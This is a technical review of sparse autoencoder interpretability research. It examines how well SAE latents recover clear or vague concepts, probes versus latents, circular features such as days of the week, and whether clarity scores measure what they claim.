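A simple example has two equally common classes, sports and business, and a latent that is either on or off. If the latent is on for 90% of sports texts and 10% of business texts, it is on for half of all texts, so $H(M)$ is 1 bit. Within each class, the latent's entropy is 0.47 bits. The score is $\sqrt{1 - 0.47}$, or about 0.73. If the latent is on for 60% of sports texts and 40% of business texts, the score falls to 0.17.

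The paper averages this score over all the latents of an SAE and compares it with the average over the model's own neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Labels | Classes | Model's neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia category | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Type of named entity | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
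| Part of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Emotion | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

The SAEs separated the classes better than the neurons did in all five datasets, but their advantage was smallest on emotions, which are probably the most loosely defined labels. An earlier version of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* also included two datasets of positive and negative opinions, and these had low scores too. On one of them, the larger SAE scored 0.219 and the smaller one scored 0.386.

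The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the rest of the table doesn't follow it. Grammar settles the part of speech of most words in a sentence, while many news stories are about both business and world affairs. Both datasets have four classes, yet the SAEs separated news topics better than parts of speech. But parts of speech label single words and topics label whole texts, so even these two datasets differ in more than clarity.

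The score also doesn't measure recovery directly, because it is an average over all latents and can be high even if no latent matches joy or anger well. The paper assigns a score of 1 to any latent whose activations all come from one class, which would include a latent that fired on a single text. SAEs have many latents that fire rarely, while ordinary neurons are usually active, so this rule probably favours SAEs, especially larger ones. The paper doesn't use a probe to test how well the activations as a whole separate the emotions.

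An experiment on removing classes gives a better idea of how mixed the latents are. The researchers tried to make the model fail on one class without harming the others. When they set the most relevant units to zero, SAE latents worked better than the model's neurons in 19 of 40 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. When they instead reduced each unit according to how typical its value was of the target class, the latents worked better in 38 of 40. Many latents seem to respond to several classes at different strengths, so switching one off affects all of those classes.

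### Overlapping clusters and star ratings

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and compare this with the set of inputs on which a latent fires. In a ReLU SAE, a latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from all other inputs. Several latents can match more concepts if an input counts only when all of them fire, because their boundaries can together enclose a region. This works as long as no outside example lies between the concept's own examples.

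One illustration of the limit used eight separate clusters of points in a plane. No point belongs to two clusters, so every cluster is equally well defined. For a cluster at the edge, one latent reached an F1 of 1. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent reached 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. These are the best results from ten training runs. The difference in scores came from the clusters' positions.

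Zhang and colleagues then used twelve partly overlapping clusters. For each cluster, they identified the latents that fire on all of its training points and found the region where those latents all fire together. Two clusters count as merged if they have the same region. When about two latents were active per input, 59% of the clusters had merged in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs. When about 64 were active, roughly three quarters of the clusters had a region that contained no other whole cluster.

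The direction of the overlap depended on the layout. Regions for inner clusters contained 92 to 95% of their outward neighbours, while regions for outer clusters contained 70 to 73% of their inward ones. When a cluster's region contained more of another cluster, its best F1 tended to be lower. When the region contained another whole cluster, the group of latents chosen for the original cluster matched a different cluster better in about four out of five cases.

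These results don't clearly support the hypothesis, because the change from separate to overlapping clusters was not a controlled reduction in clarity. The number and arrangement of the clusters changed too, and the analysis of merging covers only the overlapping set. Overlap is also different from vagueness. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a red car, which belongs to both "red" and "car". Both concepts are clear in that example, so the experiment is closer to a test of co-occurrence. An L0 of 64 is also far from sparse for points in a plane.

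Their experiment with Yelp reviews uses loosely defined labels. They split reviews into sentences, gave each sentence the star rating of its review, and trained SAEs on the output of a text-embedding model. A supervised classifier made the fewest errors on one-star sentences and the most on four-star ones, so they chose these as the easy and hard cases. Even for the easy case, the best latent in one ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.541, and combining three latents raised it only to 0.590. In a parallel experiment on images, combining five latents raised the F1 for the tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768.

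The labels alone could explain much of this contrast, although fish are also easier to define than one-star sentences. Each sentence takes its rating from the whole review, so "We arrived at seven" gets one star in an angry review and five in a delighted one, and no latent could be used to predict the rating from that sentence alone. The two experiments also use different models and different numbers of classes. The choice of easy and hard ratings has a similar problem, because a classifier can misclassify four-star sentences for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

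### Separating label noise from failed recovery

A short calculation shows how much damage bad labels can do. Suppose a concept is present in a share $\pi$ of texts, and annotators mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of all texts at random. A latent that detects the concept perfectly will then appear to have precision and recall of

$$P = 1 - \varepsilon , \qquad R = \frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon} .$$

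If 5% of the labels are wrong, a latent that detects a concept perfectly has an F1 of 0.95 when half of the texts contain the concept. When only 1% of the texts contain it, most of the positive labels are mistakes, and the latent's F1 is 0.28. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the SAE had missed the concept.

Comparing the latent with a probe guards against this mistake, but the size of the gap between them needs a correction. If a detector's true accuracy is $a$, its accuracy against randomly corrupted labels is

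$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,a .$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a probe that is actually right 95% of the time scores 77% and a latent that is right 85% of the time scores 71%, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. A study that compared raw gaps would therefore tend to underestimate how far SAE latents fall behind probes on concepts with noisier labels. On the disputed posts in HateXplain, where trained classifiers were right little more than half the time, there would be hardly any room for a gap.

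However, disagreement about vague concepts isn't random, and this can shift the result in the opposite direction. If annotators tend to call any post with a slur hateful, a probe trained on their labels will learn to do the same. An SAE is trained without the labels, so its latent for hatefulness need not follow this pattern. The probe would then predict the labels better than the latent does, even if the latent matched the model's own concept perfectly.

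*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes under several difficult conditions, including noisy labels. Averaged over the datasets, probes on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the original activations in every condition, even though a probe limited to a few latents might be expected to resist bad labels because it has fewer ways to fit the mistakes. The paper also found that simpler methods were about as good as SAEs at exposing poor-quality datasets. So there is no general sign that SAE latents cope better with bad labels. Corrupted labels are a poor imitation of vagueness, though, because the underlying concept can be perfectly clear.

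Critics have questioned whether such comparisons are fair. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, objected to using one layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few features at some other layer, in which case using the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that most evaluations use well-defined tasks with good labels, and so may underestimate the value of SAEs in messier conditions. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in the answer, but it is right that loosely defined tasks are underrepresented.

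Another way to limit the influence of labels is to ask whether one latent holds all the information that the SAE has about a concept. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, built a score on this idea. They find the accuracy $A$ of the single most predictive latent, then see how much accuracy improves as decision trees draw on more latents. The score is

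$$A \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2} ,$$

where the global term is 1 minus the average improvement, and the local term reflects how far the prediction depends on the chosen latent. If one latent is right 80% of the time and successively larger trees are right 85, 90 and 90% of the time, the average improvement is 0.083 and the global term is 0.917.

Random label errors limit the trees as much as the single latent, so they needn't reduce the global term, but they do reduce $A$. If a tenth of the toxicity labels were wrong, a perfect toxicity latent would have an $A$ of 0.9 and a score of at most 0.9. The full score is therefore still lower for concepts with noisy labels, and the global term alone is a better guide to whether a vague concept is spread over many latents.

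Härle and colleagues also trained SAEs with labels for toxicity, writing style and private information, so that chosen latents would represent those concepts. These guided SAEs isolated the concepts better and gave finer control over the model's output. A latent can evidently represent a concept as loosely defined as toxicity if it is trained on labels. But such a latent is much like a probe, so this doesn't establish that the model had a single toxicity feature for an ordinary SAE to find.

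*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor an outside embedding model. Doing without labels avoids disputes between annotators, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether an SAE found a concept they chose beforehand.

### Harmful intent

The most thorough comparison with a probe concerns whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported it in a 2025 post on negative results for SAEs. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples, with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like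 a word count. The final test used different datasets and new jailbreaks.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using only the single best latent was much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks.

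The ordinary probe predicted the same labels nearly perfectly, which shows that the activations contained the information and that noisy labels can't explain the difference. Drawing the two classes from separate datasets probably left out most of the borderline requests, so harmful intent was a fairly clear concept in this experiment, though it may sound vague.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On the new jailbreaks, it did significantly worse than the probe on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information rather than just spreading it over many latents. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. At least that half must be due to the SAE's training data, since the concept and its labels hadn't changed.

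Smith and colleagues don't claim to know what explains the rest of the gap. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many features and the SAE is working as it should. Or the feature may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it.

In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed that the experiment tests SAE quality at all. He expects that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that a slightly worse result wouldn't have troubled him, but that a large gap implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. He acknowledged that this might be because harmful intent isn't "a true concept". Marks's objection is stronger against the comparison on new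 jailbreaks than against the single latent's failure on the training examples, because there the latent failed to match the concept without having to generalise.

Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found a feature very close to harmful intent but not identical. If the model's representation of harm differs slightly from the definition in the datasets, a probe, unlike an SAE, can adapt to the datasets. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as refusals, instead of human-written labels.

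There is some evidence that SAEs learn such near misses. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the least active latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents approximately matched the letter. Most fired more widely, and one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if it represented a "b" near the start. First letters are clearly defined, so mismatches between human and model concepts aren't limited to vague concepts.

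Smith and colleagues come close to stating the hypothesis. They note that the few successful applications of SAEs tend to involve "fairly simple concepts", such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text), and they think SAEs probably capture these easily. Their impression is informed by training many SAEs, but they didn't measure it, and regular expressions differ from harmful intent in much more than how clearly they are defined.

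### Whether anyone has tested clarity directly

A direct test would rate how clearly concepts are defined, for instance by how often annotators agree, before anyone trained or searched an SAE. It would then compare these ratings with how well the SAE recovers concepts of similar frequency. No published study appears to have done this, though one may exist under a different description. The review by Lamsiyah and colleagues classifies SAE research by dictionary design, feature use and language task, but not by how clearly the target concept is defined.

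Most of the data for a test is already available. Templeton and colleagues counted how often each of their concepts occurs, so a researcher could compare concepts of equal frequency. HateXplain records each annotator's vote, so a researcher could measure agreement without collecting new labels. The hypothesis is about clear and unclear concepts, so the test needs many of each. Checking whether a latent for hatefulness does better on the posts where annotators agreed would be easy, but it would only compare clear and unclear examples of one concept.

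The harder part is finding vague concepts that a probe can detect well. If the probe also does badly, the experiment provides little evidence about the SAE, and the vaguest concepts are the most likely to be excluded for this reason. One remedy is to have many annotators label each text and use both the probe and the latent to predict the share who say yes. A text that half the annotators label yes then has a target of 0.5 instead of an arbitrary label, and a latent scores better if it responds weakly to borderline cases.

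## Clear concepts that a model does not store as a single direction

No latent may have matched harmful intent because the model has no single feature for it. Clearly defined concepts can also lack a single feature. The days of the week are clearly defined, for example, but several language models arrange them in a circle rather than along one direction. Cosine similarity and F1, as earlier sections used them, assume one direction and one threshold per feature. A concept that is represented differently can score badly on both even if the SAE has preserved the information about it.

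### The days of the week

The best-known example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that occupy several dimensions and don't reduce to simpler ones. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates depend on each other no matter how the axes are rotated. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they vary independently, because they are then two features that occur together. Dog breeds are also excluded if each breed has its own direction and no two occur at once.

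They searched for such features using a GPT-2 SAE with about 25,000 latents. They sorted its decoder directions into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them, then rebuilt the model's activations with the latents of one cluster at a time and plotted the results. After looking through about 500 clusters by hand, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for the days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

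The SAE had divided each circle among many latents because the sparsity penalty favours having few latents active at once. A latent's value can't be negative, so two latents at right angles cover only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Three latents 120 degrees apart can cover the whole circle, but most points then need two active latents. With a latent for each day, each day needs only one active latent. In a toy experiment with a continuous circle, Engels and colleagues found that ten latents spread out around the circle, with no natural choice of directions.

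To test whether a model uses the circle, they gave three models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29, while GPT-2 solved 8, about as many as guessing would. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with the new day's.

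Intervening in the plane found through the SAE also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's logit (the model's score for a possible next word) above the old answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the weekday prompts. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted plane had no useful effect. A group of latents had therefore preserved information that affects the model's answers.

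In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They found the circle where the prompt names the month, but at the final token, where the model computes the sum, they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. The circle may therefore record which month the prompt names without being the mechanism for the arithmetic.

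Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggests a continuous representation of time. In Llama-3.1-8B, explicit clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

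Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring of weekdays behaves more like seven discrete states. If so, a sparse autoencoder that learns one latent for each day hasn't failed to find the right feature. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A latent that points at Monday then has a value of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. But in natural text, the preceding words shift all seven days together, by distances comparable to the gap between two days. This would make a fixed threshold in this plane less reliable, although a latent can also use dimensions outside it. Weekdays may also be a special case because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

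### The shapes that an encoder can match

A single latent can isolate a range of values more easily on a circle than on a straight line. Suppose a model stored temperature along a straight line. "Between 15 and 20 °C" is a precise concept, but a ReLU latent that fires throughout this range must also fire on everything hotter or everything colder. If the line bends into an arc, a single flat boundary can separate any stretch from the rest, so a latent can fire on that stretch alone. Curvature can therefore make one value easier to detect, even though it prevents one direction from representing the full range of temperatures.

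Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what several encoders assume about the shape of a concept:

| Encoder | What separates concepts | Concepts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary isolates |
| TopK | Angle, with the same number of active latents for each | Those with more dimensions than *k* |
| SpaDE, their proposal | Distance from learned points | Those that distance doesn't separate |

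They first tested the encoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others. For a cluster that no line could separate, their F1 never exceeded 0.5, the score of a latent that fires on every example of the concept and on twice as many other inputs. TopK's F1 was mediocre on both, though its single best latent isolated the separable cluster quite well. The two clusters were equally well defined, as were those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a cluster surrounded by others.

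A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a *k* that suited the simplest concept was too small for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and they explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all of them across settings.

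SpaDE's encoder measures how far an activation is from a set of learned points $w_i$ and computes

$$f(x) = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2\big) .$$

Sparsemax turns a list of scores into non-negative values that add up to 1 and sets the lowest scores to zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the three latents have values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each latent fires in a limited region around its point instead of on everything past a boundary. The number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both clusters in the plane.

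The pattern continued in two trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, which determines every word's part of speech. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1 for parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their best sparsity differed from one part of speech to another. On DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten object classes and reached an F1 of 1 for a few, including tench and French horns.

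These results show that an encoder can miss a clear concept because of the concept's shape, but they don't establish how often this happens in large language models. The tests also favour SpaDE, because each input belongs to only one of the concepts scored. Ordinary text activates many concepts at once, and distance from a learned point may not separate them. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that SpaDE can split a concept into overly specialised latents.

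### Error that is not linear in the activation

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild may seem a good place to look for missed concepts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided this error in two. They fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\big(x - \hat{x} - Bx\big)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

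In public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance on new activations. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove the nonlinear error.

"Nonlinear" describes how the error relates to the activation, not the shape of the missing features. If an SAE has no latent for a feature with direction $a$ and strength $z$, the error contains $za$, which a linear map can approximately recover from the activation. The same is true of a missing circle, because it lies in a plane and projecting onto a plane is linear. If an SAE had no latents for the days of the week, the omission would therefore add mainly to the linear error.

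The experiments support this reading. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the linear error, and its latents were less interpretable. Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE has yet to learn. Removing the nonlinear error from the activations still worsened the model's predictions, in proportion to the error's size.

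Curved concepts could contribute to the nonlinear error in another way. When a few latents approximate a circle, the error is small near each latent's direction and larger between them, and no linear map can predict this variation. Poor choices by the encoder could have a similar effect, but a slower method that chose the latents' values separately for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. We therefore can't infer from the size of this error how many clear concepts an SAE has missed, or how many of them are curved.

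### When several latents recover a concept together

A defender of SAEs can reply that a circle needs more than one latent, so it is unfair to test them one at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give this reply a precise form. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a concept's values lie. An SAE captures the manifold if one small group of latents $S$ rebuilds every point $x$ on it:

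$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, w_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon , \qquad |S| \le k ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed and $k$ is the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. The limit on size is essential, because a large enough group could rebuild almost anything.

An SAE can fail to capture a manifold in two ways. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and rarely fire together. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group of them is sufficient. By this definition, an SAE with a perfect latent for each day has shattered the week, because it uses seven latents for a circle that occupies two dimensions. It therefore fails to capture the days of the week, even though it has an F1 of 1 for Monday.

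Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well groups of latents rebuilt concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions each concept occupies, which indicates dilution. For years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. 1987 may therefore have no latent of its own, but a latent for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s would together identify it.

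An SAE can keep dividing a continuous circle among more latents with no obvious place to stop. If the latents are evenly spaced and only the nearest one fires, 4 latents leave 18% of the circle's variance unexplained, 8 leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the possibility that SAEs use latents for such small gains instead of for rarer features. An SAE could then miss a rare but clear concept because it used the latent on a common curved one.

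Testing groups also makes it necessary to decide how to choose them. If a researcher uses labels to pick the latents, a large group becomes hard to distinguish from a probe. Engels and colleagues avoided labels by clustering directions, but they found few interpretable circles and listed weak clustering as one possible reason. Latents that cover distant parts of a manifold may point in very different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together or exclude each other. They fitted the model

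$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big) ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to fire together after allowing for the others, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as latents for Monday and Tuesday might.

These values grouped latents for colours, days and temperatures more cleanly than the angles between their directions did. That comparison covered only three latents per concept, which the researchers had chosen using labels. Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

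As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, methods for subspaces and manifolds change the unit of analysis. Recovery then depends on whether a group of latents rebuilds the concept, how large the group is and whether a researcher could have found it without labels. Political bias is less clearly defined than the day of the week, but both can appear as groups of latents, so this broader definition doesn't by itself favour clear concepts. A fair comparison would plot each concept's recovery score against the number of latents allowed. Otherwise, a vague concept with twenty latents could appear better recovered than a clear one with a single latent.

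## Whether scores of feature clarity measure what they claim

Researchers seldom have a list of a language model's true features, so many judge an SAE by latent clarity, or how well a short description fits each latent. Latent clarity is an unreliable guide to recovery, because partly random latents can score almost as well as trained ones, and a latent that matches a real feature can score badly. Researchers therefore can't rely on it to test whether clearly defined features are easier to recover without also using labels or probes.

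### From activating texts to a score

In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to 200 latents sampled from each SAE. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is given up to 15 of the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common. A separate copy then predicts whether each of 100 texts activates the latent, from the description and the text alone. Fifty of the texts activate the latent at various strengths, and the other 50 are random texts that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would average 0.5.

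*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". In a test like the one above, the activating texts would contain phrases such as "three wins under her belt", and the judge would correctly predict that the latent fires. Random texts seldom mention belts, so the judge would be right about nearly all of those too. The score would be close to 1, even though the latent does not respond to mentions of leather belts. The test could reveal the mistake only if some of the 50 random texts mentioned other kinds of belt.

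Clarity scores can miss merged concepts in the same way. If a latent for both baked cookies and browser cookies were described as "the word 'cookie'", a judge could be right about every text. Suppose instead that the description mentioned only baked cookies, and that 50 of 100 texts activated the latent, 5 of them about browsers. The judge would miss those 5, for a score of 0.95. Latents in one ordinary SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* averaged 0.90, so a latent that mixes two clear concepts can seem clearer than a typical one.

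### Four measures of how well a description fits

Puri and colleagues replace the single score with four measures. In their terminology, clarity is whether texts written from the description activate the latent. A language model writes these texts, and the researchers compare the latent's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. If $p$ is the chance that a written text activates the latent more strongly than a natural one (a tie counts as half), the score is

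$$|2p - 1| .$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and a $p$ of 0.9 gives 0.8. The belt latent has low clarity because most sentences that a model writes about belts don't contain the phrase that activates it.

Responsiveness uses the same formula but only natural texts, which the researchers sample from different levels of activation. A language model rates whether each text expresses the described concept clearly, partially or not at all. The researchers discard the partial cases and use $p$ to compare texts that express the concept clearly with those that don't express it at all. The belt latent scores well on responsiveness because natural texts that activate it strongly do contain the word "belt".

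Purity uses the same ratings to check whether other concepts also activate the latent strongly. It is the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only activations above the $j$-th threshold count as firing. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts express the concept. The latent fires most strongly on 10 unrelated texts, less strongly on the 10 that express the concept, and not at all on the others. Each text with the concept then beats 980 of the 990 without it, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, because the strongest activations all belong to something else.

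The remaining measure, faithfulness, is how the latent affects what the model writes. Researchers set the latent to various strengths and record how much more often the concept appears in the model's output than when the latent is off.

According to *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the main difference between these measures is that clarity penalizes descriptions that are too broad, such as "belt", while responsiveness and purity penalize those that are too narrow. If a latent for dogs were described as "dachshunds", every text written from the description might activate it, but many of the natural texts that activate it would be about other breeds.

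The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Puri and colleagues scored neurons and SAE latents from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using their own descriptions and those on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents:

| Units | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
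| SAE, 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The neurons scored higher than the latents on clarity and lower on purity. For the smaller SAE, the new descriptions raised clarity by 0.14, while a dictionary four times as large lowered it by 0.11. Clarity also depended on the model that wrote the descriptions: it was 0.39 with the weakest model tested and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Clarity scores therefore partly measure how good the description is, and a researcher can raise them without changing the SAE.

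A latent can also score well without representing a single concept. Puri and colleagues accept a latent that responds to several unrelated topics, provided its description covers them all. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text could score well if its description listed all four.

Discarding partial cases is a particular problem when studying vague concepts. A latent for hatefulness could score well on responsiveness and purity even if it responded erratically to borderline posts. In one set of ratings, GPT-4o judged that 19,716 texts clearly expressed the described concept and 24,766 partially expressed it, so discarding the partial cases would exclude more than half of the texts with any sign of the concept. GPT-4o mini agreed with only 45% of the "partial" ratings, compared with 79% of the "clear" ones and 93% of the "absent" ones.

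### Scores from partly random autoencoders

If interpretability scores reflect what an SAE has learned, they should fall when part of the SAE can't learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on Gemma-2-2B by keeping parts of the SAE at or near random values during training. One version has fixed random decoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. Another has a fixed random encoder, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

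The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation (0.87 in the paper's abstract), compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one. Some latents in the partly random SAEs fit abstract descriptions, such as words about kindness and positive traits. Partly random SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones on other tests. They had an accuracy of 0.69 at detecting a labelled concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. On editing facts, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

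The soft-frozen directions probably match the model's features poorly. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn about 37 degrees from its starting point. If the starting directions are uniformly random, even the nearest of the SAE's 73,728 directions will typically start about 85 degrees from any given feature. If it turns as far as it can toward the feature, it will still be about 48 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.67. Hardly any features would count as recovered at the usual threshold of 0.9, yet the interpretability score is almost unchanged.

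But automated interpretation measures when a latent fires, which the soft-frozen SAE's encoder could still learn. Its latents could have a high F1 for real concepts even though their decoder directions are wrong. The fixed random encoder is a fairer test of whether the score detects learned firing patterns. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The experiment shows that a high interpretability score is poor evidence of a correct direction, but it doesn't show that the score is insensitive to learning. The interpretability comparison also comes from one run with 200 latents per SAE.

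Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), whom Puri and colleagues cite, randomized the language model instead and stated the result in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Bricken and colleagues similarly found single-word latents after shuffling a model's weights.

### Testing the scores themselves

Mencattini and colleagues tested nine measures from SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests, against their theory. In that theory, allowing more active latents or more error can never raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity. They argue that a good measure of polysemanticity should show the same pattern across trained SAEs.

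They compared pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. They then computed $V$, the share of pairs in which a measure rated that SAE as less polysemantic than the other, contrary to the expected pattern. A $V$ of 0 is ideal and a random measure would get 0.5. They also computed a rank correlation $\rho$ between the looseness of the limits and purity, for which 1 is ideal. Four of the results for TopK SAEs on Gemma were:

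| Measure | $V$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| Unlearning (removal of knowledge) | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Sparse probing (classification from a few latents) | 0.35 | 0.19 |

No measure of feature clarity clearly passed, and automated interpretation did worst even though it takes the most resources. With ReLU SAEs, every measure except splitting went in the wrong direction.

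This test may be too strict. The theorem concerns the purest SAE possible within each pair of limits, but researchers don't train ordinary SAEs to be as pure as possible. Suppose SAE B's training stopped early, leaving it with more active latents and a higher error than SAE A, and B's latents are also more mixed. A perfect measure would rate A as purer, and the test would count that as a violation. Mencattini and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, but the conditions may not even be necessary for comparing individual trained SAEs. The result does show that automated interpretation tends to give higher scores to SAEs that reconstruct activations well with few latents, but we don't know whether those SAEs have purer latents.

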